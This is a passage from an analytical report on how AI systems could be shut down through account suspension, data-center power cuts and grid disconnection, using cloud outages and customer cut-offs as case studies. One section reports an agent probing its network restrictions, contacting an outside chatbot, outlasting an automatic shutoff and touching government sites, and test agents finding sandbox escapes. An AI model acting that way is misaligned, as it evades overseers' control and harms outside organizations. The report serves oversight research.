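Software that requested Fable 5 by name had a more immediate problem. *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*, from the small technology news site devtake, reports that the programmer Simon Willison saw one last request succeed before the next returned an error. It also quotes Vercel, whose gateway passes requests to models from many developers, as saying it was suspending Fable 5 for all users and did not know "if or when" it would return. Fixing such a program may only require changing the model's name in the code, but someone has to notice the fault and check that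 the substitute works well enough.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to disable or reroute affected software and to record which substitute they used. It also told them to check whether a supplier might keep sending requests to the suspended model. That advice shows how hard it can be to stop a model that several companies resell. The developer can disable it centrally, as Anthropic did, only if it also controls the resellers' copies or the resellers cooperate.

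Anthropic apologised for the disruption but gave no estimate of what it cost customers. None of these accounts describes an injury, a failed public service or a large business loss. That is mildly reassuring evidence about the effects of withdrawing a brand-new model while older ones keep running. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if every model stopped, or if a model were withdrawn after customers had spent a year building on it.

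Some of the loss continued after the suspension ended. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8.

### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI's pause three months later was its own decision. On 20 September one of its agents was supposed to answer a difficult question without internet access. It looked for gaps in the network restrictions, reached a chatbot outside the company and sent it 18 requests for help, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. An automatic shutoff failed, and staff stopped the test by hand two and a half hours after the alert.

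OpenAI stopped that training run. It later extended the pause to "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Agents work through inference with tool use. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the decision to widen the pause to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer.

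The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That count must start with the single run on 20 September. If the Los Angeles Times dates the wider pause correctly, it lasted only about six days.

OpenAI seems to have paused only its own use of its best models, since it later said that it had resumed "internal inference". Its announcement of the pause could be read to include tool use in ChatGPT, because a customer who asks for a web search is also using inference with tools, but the press accounts mention no interruption for customers. If the pause was only internal, it didn't affect ChatGPT's users, but OpenAI's researchers lost up to 11 days of work on those models. They could presumably still use weaker models, which the pause didn't cover.

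The outsiders with reason to complain were those the agents had affected before the pause. Agents had found developer keys, which give programs access to data, at the Department of Education. They had also reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission without being told to. Officials found no access to private data in either case, but by late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents.

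OpenAI made further security testing a condition for restarting. It had teams of agents try to escape their closed environments, and they found several ways out. One exploited a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in much web software. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems, and that Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions.

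Outsiders therefore gained something from this pause, but only because OpenAI kept enough computers on to run the tests. Cutting the power to a whole campus would also have stopped the original agent, but OpenAI would then have had to run the search for escape routes somewhere else or wait for the power to return.

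## When a shared region fails: Amazon in Virginia in 2025 and in the Gulf in 2026

The power failure in Columbus took down one zone and left the other two working. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, has since had two much larger failures. On 20 October 2025, a software fault disrupted its Northern Virginia region for about 15 hours without damaging any buildings. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain, and Amazon was still trying to restore service there in May. Unrelated businesses share all three regions, so nearly everyone affected had nothing to do with the cause.

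### An empty address list

The Virginia failure began in DynamoDB, a database that Amazon rents to customers and also uses to run many of its own services. Before a program can contact DynamoDB, it has to look up the database's network address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. Many machines share DynamoDB's traffic and their addresses change often, so Amazon uses software to update the DNS records.

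AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two programs involved. The Planner regularly draws up a new list of addresses. The Enactor installs the list in DNS, and Amazon runs three independent copies of it in three availability zones, so that losing a zone won't stop the updates. That night two of the copies got in each other's way:

1. One copy checked that its list was newer than the one in use and began installing it, but ran unusually slowly.
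2. The Planner produced several newer lists in the meantime, and another copy quickly installed one of them.
3. The slow copy finally reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new list with its old one. It didn't repeat the check it had made at the start.
4. The faster copy then deleted all the lists that were much older than its own, including the one now in use.

DynamoDB's entry for Virginia had no addresses, and none of the three copies could install another list, so engineers had to repair it by hand. This fault could happen only because there was more than one copy, though the extra copies would have helped if a fire had destroyed a zone.

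NPR's *Outage at Amazon Web Services disrupts websites across the internet* (2025), published the same day, attributes the outage to an error in a software update. Amazon's later, more detailed account describes a flaw that was already in the software.

### How the fault spread

The addresses disappeared at 2:48 am Eastern time. Engineers found the cause within an hour and restored them at 5:25 am, but by then the fault had spread to services that depend on DynamoDB.

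The most serious damage was to EC2, Amazon's virtual machine service. Its management software keeps a "lease" on every physical server, a temporary record that the two are in contact, and needs DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. The leases gradually expired during the outage. EC2 doesn't start new machines on a server without a lease, so it rejected customers' requests for lack of capacity even though the servers still worked.

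When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew the leases, but there were so many that the attempts timed out before they could finish. The software queued the failed attempts again and fell further behind. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited incoming requests, restarted parts of the software and had restored all the leases by 8:28 am.

New machines could then start, but a backlog of network updates left many of them without a working connection. This disrupted the load balancers, which spread a customer's traffic over several machines and stop using any machine that fails a regular test. Some machines kept alternating between failing and passing. The extra load slowed the tests and triggered an automatic failover between zones. The failover was meant to protect against the loss of a zone, but it made the outage worse by taking working capacity out of service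 until engineers turned it off at 12:36 pm.

The table gives the time from the start of each problem to full recovery. Several services worked for part of that time.

| What customers had trouble with | Time to full recovery |
|---|---|
| Signing in to manage their machines | 1 hour 34 minutes |
| Connecting to DynamoDB | 2 hours 52 minutes |
| Load balancers | 8 hours 39 minutes |
| Amazon Connect, a service for call centers | 13 hours 24 minutes |
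| Starting new machines | 14 hours 2 minutes |
| Redshift, a database for analysing business data | About 28 hours for the last customers |

Machines that customers had started before the fault kept running throughout, although programs on them that needed DynamoDB could fail. Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) reports that businesses with a fixed set of machines had less trouble after the first few hours. Companies that needed more machines for the morning rush, such as those in transport and trading, had the most trouble.

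A dangerous model on one of the running machines would have kept running too. Disabling a region's control plane would therefore be a poor way to stop an AI system, because the model could continue running on its existing machines while other customers would be unable to start replacements for theirs.

### Customers whose machines were elsewhere

Amazon intends its regions to fail separately, but some services that customers use everywhere depend on Virginia. During the outage, TechSpot (2025) reports, Amazon warned of trouble with global features such as changes to the permissions on a customer's account. Its later account gives several examples of damage beyond the region:

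- Some customers couldn't sign in to the web page from which they manage machines in other regions.
- For about an hour and a half, Redshift customers in every region couldn't run queries with their ordinary Amazon logins, because Redshift looked up those users in Virginia. Customers with separate Redshift logins had no such trouble.
- Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use the copies, but changes passed between them and Virginia only after a long delay.
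- Amazon's own support site moved to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate customers. It could cope if a system that supplies account details gave no answer, but this time the system gave wrong ones.

*AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network monitoring company ThousandEyes, explains that even an application running in several regions could stop if it relied on Virginia to coordinate its machines or copy its data. A second region is therefore a full backup only if the service can run without the first.

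Some of this sharing is deliberate. In its explanation of an earlier failure in Virginia, AWS (2021) describes an internal network that carries monitoring, login checks and parts of the EC2 control plane. Customers' programs run on a different network but depend on these services.

### Who was hit

Saudi Gazette's *Amazon services showing 'signs of recovery'* (2025) lists British sites affected by the fault in Virginia, including Lloyds and Halifax banks, National Rail and the tax office, HMRC. Lloyds may have had machines in Virginia or may only have used a supplier that did. NPR names the payment app Venmo, the brokerage Robinhood and United Airlines. Parametrix adds the taxi app Lyft and ordering systems at McDonald's. People calling businesses that used Amazon Connect heard busy tones, error messages or silence.

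AI services failed as well. The AI search engine Perplexity went down, and its chief executive blamed AWS, according to TechSpot. ChatGPT users had trouble logging in for about two hours, according to a copy of OpenAI's notice in IsDown's *Single Sign On (SSO) login issues* (2025). The notice doesn't mention Amazon, but Tom's Guide (2025) linked the trouble to Amazon's outage that morning. The timing fits, since OpenAI reported signs of recovery at 5:43 am, three minutes after DynamoDB had fully recovered.

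OpenAI didn't sign its computing agreement with Amazon until the following month, so the chips running ChatGPT were probably in other companies' data centers and working normally. A dedicated campus would not have helped people who couldn't log in.

Estimates of the outage's reach depend on what is counted. BBC News' *What caused the AWS outage* (2025) gives more than 1,000 companies. Salina Post (2025) cites the outage tracker Downdetector, which received over 11 million user reports about more than 2,500 companies. TechRadar's *Downtime caused historic issues in 2025* (2025) gives a later count of over 17 million reports from the technology company Ookla. CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, estimates nearly 70,000 organizations. User reports miss failures that the public can't see, such as a stalled payroll system, while CyberCube's estimate comes from a model of who depends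 on the region.

### What the Virginia outage cost

Parametrix estimates that US companies lost $500 million to $650 million. It sells insurance that pays automatically after an outage, so a large figure helps its business. In the article that gives the estimate, Parametrix also argues that ordinary policies would pay most victims nothing. It explains how it monitors cloud services, but not how it converts hours of downtime into dollars.

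CyberCube's preliminary estimate of what insurers might pay runs from $38 million to $581 million, with most outcomes toward the low end. The top of that range appears close to Parametrix's range, which is not limited to insured losses. Many policies cover an outage only after it has lasted 8 to 12 hours, so most of the loss may be uninsured. CyberCube, whose customers are insurers, describes the event as well within their expectations.

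The Express Tribune's *AWS outage leads to estimated losses of $75 million per hour* relies on an estimate by Tenscope, a design agency, that Amazon itself lost about $72.8 million an hour. That figure equals Amazon's total 2024 sales, about $638 billion, divided by the hours in a year. Tenscope seems to have assumed, implausibly, that Amazon sold nothing anywhere during the outage and never recovered those sales.

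US companies plausibly lost hundreds of millions of dollars, but more precise estimates are not very reliable. The affected companies probably bore most of the loss themselves. Coyer and Alafriz (2025), in *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks*, report that contracts and insurance provide little relief in such outages, and that smaller firms have little power to negotiate better terms with a provider like AWS.

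### Two zones out of three in the UAE

Amazon's UAE region has three zones, mec1-az1, mec1-az2 and mec1-az3. On the afternoon of 1 March 2026, local time, mec1-az2 went down. Amazon first said that "objects" had struck the data center and created "sparks and fire" (quoted by 404 Media). It later confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had landed near a facility in Bahrain (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). The strikes damaged buildings and power supplies, and Fortune (2026) adds that firefighting caused water damage.

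The zones failed at different times, so we can compare the loss of one with the loss of two. For about 18 hours only mec1-az2 was down, and Amazon's file storage service, S3, kept working normally because Amazon had designed it to survive the complete loss of one zone. On the morning of 2 March mec1-az3 lost power too. According to Amazon's notices, copied in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), S3 and DynamoDB then began to fail, along with many services that depend on them. Machines already running in the undamaged zone should have continued, but nobody could start a new machine anywhere in the region.

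The outage disrupted banking, payments, taxi apps, food delivery and business software, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The Gulf business publication EnterpriseAM names the taxi app Careem, the food delivery app Talabat, the trading app Sarwa and the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay among those affected. All five were working again within days, long before Amazon could repair its buildings.

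Amazon's forecasts became steadily worse:

| Date in 2026 | State of Amazon's Gulf regions |
|---|---|
| 2 March | Amazon expects repairs in the UAE to take at least a day |
| 3 March | UAE customers can save and read new files but often can't read older ones |
| 11 March | Services in both countries are still disrupted |
| Later in March | Drone activity disrupts the Bahrain region again |
| 30 April | Amazon expects restoration in both countries to take several months |
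| By mid-May | Amazon can't restore data stored only in mec1-az2 |

The entry for 11 March comes from an unsigned summary, *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The account of the second disruption in Bahrain comes from Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, and the April forecast comes from Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*.

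Amazon's notice about the lost data appears in StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard* and, more fully, in its *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*. The fuller copy lists all three UAE zones as affected, including mec1-az1, which had been operating normally in early March. In the notice, Amazon doesn't explain this change, but it promises an update on restoring services "in the coming months".

### How customers moved away

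Amazon urged customers to move to its regions in Europe, the United States or the Asia-Pacific. To move, a customer needed a copy of its data outside the damaged zones, machines in the new region and a way to direct its users there. EnterpriseAM moved its own website to another Amazon region and restored the missing data by hand from computers in its office.

With two zones down, customers also had trouble using the web page and command-line program that control their machines, which made it harder to move out of the region. Amazon prioritized restoring the tools for backing up and moving data.

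Companies that rented through a supplier also had to wait for the supplier's advice. Red Hat, which sells a software platform that runs on Amazon's machines, advised customers on the afternoon of 2 March to move their work to another zone (*AWS Outage*, 2026). Amazon had reported almost seven hours earlier that nobody could start new machines in the region, so that advice could have helped only customers with machines already running in the third zone. About four hours after its first advice, Red Hat told customers to recover from backups in other regions, ideally in Europe.

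Amazon wrote in its later notice that most customers had been able to resume operations elsewhere, and it similarly says that "a large number" in Bahrain had already moved. Amazon has an interest in presenting the recovery favorably. A company can also resume operations without recovering all its records, and any customer whose only copy of its data was in mec1-az2 lost that data permanently.

Rules on where data must stay can also prevent a customer from moving abroad, even if it has a complete copy of its data ready to send. Amazon told customers to consider such rules when choosing a new region, but it had no second region in the UAE.

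### Why spare zones weren't enough

Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, attributes the wide disruption to simultaneous damage at several sites, which the usual cloud backups couldn't handle. The cost of spare capacity helps to explain why. If a customer spreads its work evenly over several zones, the remaining machines can take over only if they have enough room:

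highest safe load = (zones − zones lost) ÷ zones

With three zones, a customer can survive the loss of one if its machines are no more than 67% busy. To survive the loss of two, it must keep them no more than 33% busy, so it has to rent three times as many machines as it normally needs, and few businesses would pay for that.

Stored files have a similar limit. Suppose a storage service splits each file into three coded pieces, puts one in each of three zones, and can rebuild the file from any two. Every file survives if one zone burns down, but if two do, the service can't rebuild any of them, even though a third of the pieces are undamaged. It could still save new files in the remaining zone by changing how it stores them. Amazon also changed its software so that S3 could work with what was left, and new files became readable before old ones did.

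Spare zones protect a region well if zones fail for unrelated reasons. If each of three zones independently has a 1% chance of being down on a given day, the chance that at least two are down is only about 0.03%. But a shared fault with a daily chance of just 0.1% would be over three times as likely to stop the region. Adding zones would reduce the risk from independent failures but barely change the risk from a shared fault. In the UAE the shared cause was a war, which put several buildings within range of the same attack.

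Software caused the Virginia failure. Amazon uses a single DynamoDB address list for the whole region because that makes capacity easier to manage, so a seventh zone would have used the same empty list as the other six. Damage to the control plane can also vary between zones. Parametrix found that, for just over three hours, customers had serious problems starting machines in three of the six zones and only minor ones in the rest. They couldn't have known in advance which zones would fare better.

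### What would differ in a planned shutdown

Neither event was an attempt to stop an AI model, although AI may have been connected to the choice of targets in the Gulf. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an unsigned summary, reports that the US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude. It also reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain site because of US military work there, but it isn't clear that this work involved AI.

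*Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that in April the Guards threatened technology targets in a video that showed Stargate UAE, a site for OpenAI. If that site serves only OpenAI, an attack on it would probably harm taxi apps and banks less than the March strikes did.

An operator planning a shutdown could also warn its tenants. With a day's notice, many could copy their data and start machines in another region before the power went off. In an emergency, they might get only minutes of warning, and the first hours would then look more like those in the UAE.

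The lasting harm should be smaller, because a power cut normally leaves the disks intact. Even a tenant without a backup should get most of its data back when the power returns, unlike the UAE customers whose only copies were in mec1-az2.

Restarting a whole region could still be slow. The servers in Virginia never lost power, yet Amazon needed almost 12 hours after repairing DynamoDB's address list to get most services back to normal. After a regional power cut, the management software might have to renew every server's lease at once, which is what overwhelmed it in October. Amazon has promised new tests of that recovery process.

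The other regions would also need enough spare capacity. Amazon could direct its Gulf customers to regions on three continents, and most were able to move. But Parametrix describes Northern Virginia as the world's largest cloud region. If an operator shut it down for weeks, far more customers would need machines elsewhere at the same time, and even those with complete backups might have nowhere to restore them.

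## Cutting off one customer and leaving the rest running

The failures in Virginia and the Gulf hit whole regions, but a provider that wants to stop a single customer can usually close that customer's account and keep the building running. Amazon does this routinely. In 2020 it acted against about 75 accounts over fraudulent, illegal or otherwise prohibited content, according to AWS's *Response to Congress Letter re Parler Suspension* (2021). If a provider can stop an AI system in the same way, other customers in the building, such as a bank, can keep running, and there is much less reason to give AI its own site.

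### From the account to the rack

A provider would normally start with software and turn to the hardware only if the software failed:

1. Suspend the account. The customer can no longer start machines or change settings. This comes first because many customers use software that automatically replaces any machine that stops.
2. Revoke the credentials. Programs log in with their own keys and temporary passes, some of which work until they expire. The provider cancels them so that nobody can use them to reach data or other machines.
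3. Stop the machines. This ends the computation and clears the working memory, but the disks keep their contents.
4. Isolate the network. The provider blocks traffic to and from any machine that is still running. The machine may go on computing, but it can't send the results anywhere.
5. Power down the racks. Staff cut the electricity to the customer's servers, with remote switches or by hand.

If a system is doing harm over the network, it makes sense to change the order and isolate it first, which also preserves its working memory for investigators.

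Google groups a customer's machines and data into projects, and it combines several of these steps when it suspends one. It shuts down the project's work and locks its users out, according to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*. Google can also suspend a single user, but that user's projects keep running if they have another active owner. Suspending a billing account stops every project attached to it. If a hospital paid for an AI experiment and its patient records through the same billing account, suspending that account would cut off both.

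An account suspension is fairly easy to undo. Google waits nine months before it marks a suspended project for deletion. It reviews appeals within two business days, which is still a long time for a business suspended by mistake.

Cutting off only one customer is harder to do by powering down racks. Providers often run several customers' virtual machines on one ordinary server, so cutting its power stops all of them. A large AI job usually fills whole servers and often whole racks, so staff can shut it down without stopping other customers' work if they know which racks it is using. But the control plane holds the record of who is using which server, so staff may still depend on that software to find the right racks. An offline copy of the record would help, though it would go out of date as customers came and went.

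Cloud providers' standard contracts give them clear legal grounds to cut off a customer quickly. AWS may suspend a customer's access to any part of its service "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably decides that the customer's use poses a security risk or could harm other customers' systems. Google may suspend a project without warning if a violation creates a security emergency. These published terms are firmer than the right Musk claimed to reclaim SpaceX's chips from Anthropic, although large AI developers probably negotiate their own contracts with Amazon and Google too.

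The AWS agreement also rules out claims for lost profits and caps most other claims at what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months. A manager who has minutes to decide whether to cut off a customer therefore has less to fear from a mistake.

### Amazon and Parler

Parler was a social network popular with American conservatives. It ran on AWS and paid more than $300,000 a month for hosting, according to BuzzFeed News. Starting in November 2020, AWS sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. On 6 January 2021 a crowd of Donald Trump's supporters, many of them Parler users, stormed the US Capitol.

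On Saturday, 9 January, AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend the account at 11:59 pm Pacific time the next day. Parler had received complaints for weeks but had less than two days' notice of the suspension. AWS suspended the account on schedule, and Parler went offline overnight, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021).

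How much AWS switched off is less certain. AWS later told two members of Congress that it had suspended only the services that made the site public, and had left Parler's account and its other services open. But the judge's summary of the notice refers to "all services". AWS was being accused of political bias when it wrote to Congress, so it had a reason to make the cut sound narrow. Either way, none of the users behind Parler's claimed 15 million accounts could reach the site. But Parler's engineers would have needed some access to collect the data AWS had promised to preserve for the move.

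Parler sued AWS on 11 January and asked the court to restore its service. Ten days later the judge refused, because the contract let AWS suspend or terminate the service as soon as AWS gave notice of a breach. A ruling in Parler's favour would still have come too late to prevent the shutdown.

Finding a new host took much longer than Parler expected. Its chief executive, John Matze, had predicted up to a week offline. *Parler reappears, but its full return could take some time* (Lanxon and Thomson, 2021) reports that about a week later Parler put up a page with a statement from him. It used DDoS-Guard, which *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* (Rosenblatt, 2021) describes as a Russian-owned service. The social network returned on 15 February, five weeks after the cut-off, on machines belonging to SkySilk, a company near Los Angeles. WHYY's *After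 weeks of being offline, Parler finds a new web host* reports that the site was very slow, took no new users and didn't seem to work on phones. SiliconANGLE's *Right-leaning social network Parler is back online after finding new web host* (2021) reports that older posts were missing too.

None of these accounts mentions another AWS customer losing service. AWS might not have disclosed such an outage, but reporters were watching the cut-off closely and would probably have noticed if unrelated websites had gone down with Parler.

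### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft took longer to cut off Unit 8200, an Israeli military unit that intercepts communications, and the unit seems to have moved its data first. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by an outside law firm. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's services. Microsoft had warned Israeli officials late the week before, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*.

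Microsoft cut off only some of the Israeli defense ministry's services. It disabled "specified" subscriptions, including some storage and AI services, Smith writes in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. Azure subscriptions are roughly equivalent to Google's projects. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued, and the military remained a customer, according to the Guardian text published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

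Neither Smith nor the press accounts mention any effect on other customers. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief* (2026), the unit had a "customised and segregated area" within Azure. This separation probably made the area easier to disable without affecting anyone else.

By then there may have been little left to switch off. The Guardian found that the unit appeared to have moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data center in the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources cited in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's extract said the unit planned to transfer them to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. In May 2026, JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties* cited a report that some Israeli defense systems had since moved to Amazon and Google, but it did not identify them as Unit 8200's.

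According to leaked documents, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data in the Netherlands, though not all of it necessarily belonged to Unit 8200. Moving that much in five days would have required a connection of about 213 gigabits per second. An AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up only 2 terabytes, so a customer could copy it elsewhere at the same speed in about 75 seconds.

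Both Parler and Unit 8200 got at least a day's notice, which is fair to a customer in an ordinary dispute. A provider trying to contain a dangerous model would have to lock the account before or while notifying the customer. It would also have to freeze the customer's storage. AWS promised Parler that it could still collect its files, but a customer running a dangerous model could use those files to restart it on another company's chips. An innocent customer locked out this way would have no time to save its work or switch to a backup system.

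### Finding the right account

A cloud provider can cut off one customer only if it knows which account runs the AI system. That is easy when OpenAI or Anthropic rents thousands of chips under its own name, but much harder when someone runs a stolen model under a false name, because cloud providers promise not to look at what their customers store.

Microsoft kept that promise during its investigation by searching its own financial records, internal documents and messages, and never opening the unit's files. Smith thanked The Guardian because some of its sources had information that Microsoft couldn't access. The outside investigators didn't examine the files either, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). So Microsoft acted on evidence about the customer and its consumption without establishing exactly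 what the customer was storing.

Amazon also relies heavily on outsiders to report abuse. Its staff review an account after a report, and AWS told Congress that no algorithm drives this review. Outsiders could complain about Parler because its posts were public, but they can't see a model running privately on rented chips. The provider might notice unusual chip use or network traffic, but many legitimate customers also run AI, so some researchers propose ways of tracing AI systems.

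A customer can have several accounts, as AWS points out, and suspending one may not stop the others. The suspended account could also belong to a victim. Google Cloud lists compromised keys and login details among the abuses it handles. If an intruder ran a model on a shop's account, suspending the whole account would stop the shop's website along with the model. A careful provider would try to stop only the machines the intruder was using, but that takes longer and is easier to get wrong.

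Shutting down a system with copies at several providers requires each of them to act. AWS told Congress that it had no contact with Apple or Google about Parler, although both removed Parler from their app stores at about the same time. In an emergency, this lack of coordination would be a weakness, because the system could keep running wherever a provider was slow to act. But providers have a legal reason not to coordinate. Parler accused AWS of conspiring with Twitter to restrain competition, and although the judge found no evidence of this, companies that jointly cut off a customer would invite the same claim. A government order or a procedure agreed in advance would probably make them more willing to act together.

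### When the provider can't trust its own software

A provider suspends accounts, revokes credentials and stops machines through the control plane, the software that manages the cloud. Most network isolation goes through it too. If the control plane may be compromised, the provider can't rely on any of these steps, or on its list of the racks the customer is using.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) compare methods that governments could use to restrict AI. They warn that software for monitoring or restricting AI work may be easier to subvert than other methods, and they rate it as lacking even working prototypes. They see no technological hurdle to controls at the data center itself, such as switches that disable chips or limits on the connections between them. Their low rating for software concerns policing AI work when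 someone may be trying to evade the controls. That task is harder than suspending an account, which providers do all the time, so the rating doesn't mean that suspension fails.

A provider in this position has to fall back on the wider cuts that staff can make by hand, which in a shared region also stop the neighbours. The value of a separate site to these bystanders is roughly:

expected damage avoided = chance that the selective cut fails × damage from the wider cut

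In the invented examples from the start of this report, a ten-hour shutdown cost the other customers $2.3 million in the hall and $22 million in the region.

| Chance that the selective cut fails | Damage avoided if the wider cut is a hall | Damage avoided if the wider cut is a region |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $23,000 | $220,000 |
| 50% | $1.15 million | $11 million |

At 1%, protecting the neighbours is a poor reason to build a separate site. At 50%, it is a much better one.

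The Parler and Unit 8200 cases support a low figure for ordinary disputes. The providers knew both customers by name, and neither customer is reported to have interfered with the provider's software. The cases are therefore very weak evidence about a system that might interfere, which is the kind a provider would most urgently need to stop.

The calculation also assumes that the system is running only on the dedicated campus. If somebody is running a copy under an unknown account in an ordinary cloud region, shutting down the campus won't stop it, and the provider still has to search for the account.

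A provider could get some of the same protection without a separate campus. It could keep AI chips in their own halls within a shared region and give those halls power switches that work independently of the control plane. Staff could then shut down the AI halls by hand while the bank's servers kept running next door.

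## The power grid when a large site drops off

Switching off power to the AI halls alone would spare the bank next door, but it would still take a very large customer off the electricity grid. At every moment, power stations have to produce as much electricity as customers use. If a gigawatt of demand disappears, the stations keep producing that gigawatt for a few seconds, and the surplus speeds up their spinning generators. The grid's frequency then rises above its normal level, which in North America is 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz (Hz). Voltage near the site also rises, because a line loses less voltage when it carries less power.

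Small rises in grid voltage or frequency do no harm. If the rises are too large, generators and other equipment disconnect to avoid damage, and each disconnection can set off others until homes and hospitals lose power.

### The accidents in Northern Virginia

On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-center demand in Northern Virginia dropped off the grid because a single part on a power line broke. The timings in the table come from *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid.

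| Time after the first fault | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A lightning arrester fails and causes a short circuit, and the line switches off |
| 0.5 seconds | Both ends of the line reconnect automatically, but the short circuit is still there |
| 16 seconds | One end tries again, and about 1,260 MW of data-center demand leaves the grid |
| 21 to 82 seconds | Three more attempts fail, and the line stays off |
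| About 4 minutes | The grid's frequency returns to normal |
| Hours later | The 1,260 MW comes back |

Each fault cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal for less than a tenth of a second. Data centers have batteries or flywheels that take over instantly during such a dip, and many can switch back automatically a moment later. But at some of these sites, the controls also counted the dips, and after three within a minute they switched the site to backup power until somebody reconnected it by hand. Most of the load therefore dropped off at the third dip, without the electricity company disconnecting any of it.

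Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and voltage at 7% above normal. Operators lowered the voltage by switching off capacitor banks, equipment that normally raises it. NERC judged that neither reading was dangerous.

This affected the grid much as a deliberate shutdown of 1,500 MW would have. It also suggests that cutting the grid supply may not stop a model, because the data centers had switched to backup power to keep their computers running and stayed off the grid for hours.

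A similar loss of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and several other states, puts the July loss at about 3,800 MW. Another line failed, and 2,970 MW of data centers switched to backup power. This raised the voltage so much that a second wave of 1,099 MW disconnected. The two waves add up to more than the total, perhaps because some load returned in between. PJM's operators brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 allowed by the standard, and saw no significant effect on reliability.

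Cutting off one campus could push nearby data centers onto backup power, which sometimes fails, as it did at Google's Columbus zone in 2025. A business in one of those data centers could then go offline even though the shutdown targeted a different site.

### Alerts and new rules

NERC sent utilities recommendations on large loads in September 2025. The replies showed that most utilities lacked adequate procedures for data centers, and on 4 May 2026 NERC issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the alert to demand dropping and swinging within seconds, which left operators little or no time to respond.

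The alert recommends that utilities take seven actions, including studying what would happen if many data centers dropped off together and installing recorders to capture what each site does during a fault. Utilities had to report on their progress by 3 August but face no penalty if they take none of the actions. In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write enforceable standards. The first set is due by the end of 2026, but PJM does not expect the minimum requirements for staying connected during a disturbance until 2027.

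Since 1 August 2026, Texas has had rules on how large computing sites must ride through brief changes in voltage and frequency, according to the *PUCT Report* (2026) from ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid. Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* reports that a NERC working group has proposed these rules as a baseline for the rest of the country.

All this is meant to prevent accidental disconnections, so a site that stays connected through every lightning strike will still drop off if its operator cuts the power on purpose. Two parts of NERC's alert would help with a planned shutdown. NERC says grid operators should have a direct line to each site, so the site could warn them. It also says planners should ask how fast each site can raise and lower its demand, and whether it does AI training, inference or something else, which outsiders usually can't tell.

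### Stopping a site the size of Abilene

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts a site's total power at about 1.3 times its IT power. At that ratio, the 824 MW of IT power in Abilene corresponds to a total of roughly 1,070 MW, or 134 MW for each of the eight buildings.

ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) gives 3,200 MW as the most demand the Texas grid can lose at once and remain stable. Abilene's demand is a third of that, so an abrupt cut there would probably not cause a blackout on its own. Losing three such sites at once would reach the limit. Until recently, so few sites could not have reached it. Gravois's *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024* (2025) reports that all the large loads ERCOT had approved by then had never drawn more than 3,352 MW together, so nearly all of them would have had to stop at once.

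A standard formula gives the speed at which frequency starts to rise:

rise in Hz per second = 60 × MW lost ÷ (2 × energy stored in the spinning generators, in megawatt-seconds)

The table assumes 200,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy, which is an invented round number. The real figure changes depending on which power stations are running.

| Kind of stop | Largest single loss | Initial rise in frequency | Time until the last building is off |
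|---|---|---|---|
| Three sites at once | 3,210 MW | 0.48 Hz per second | None |
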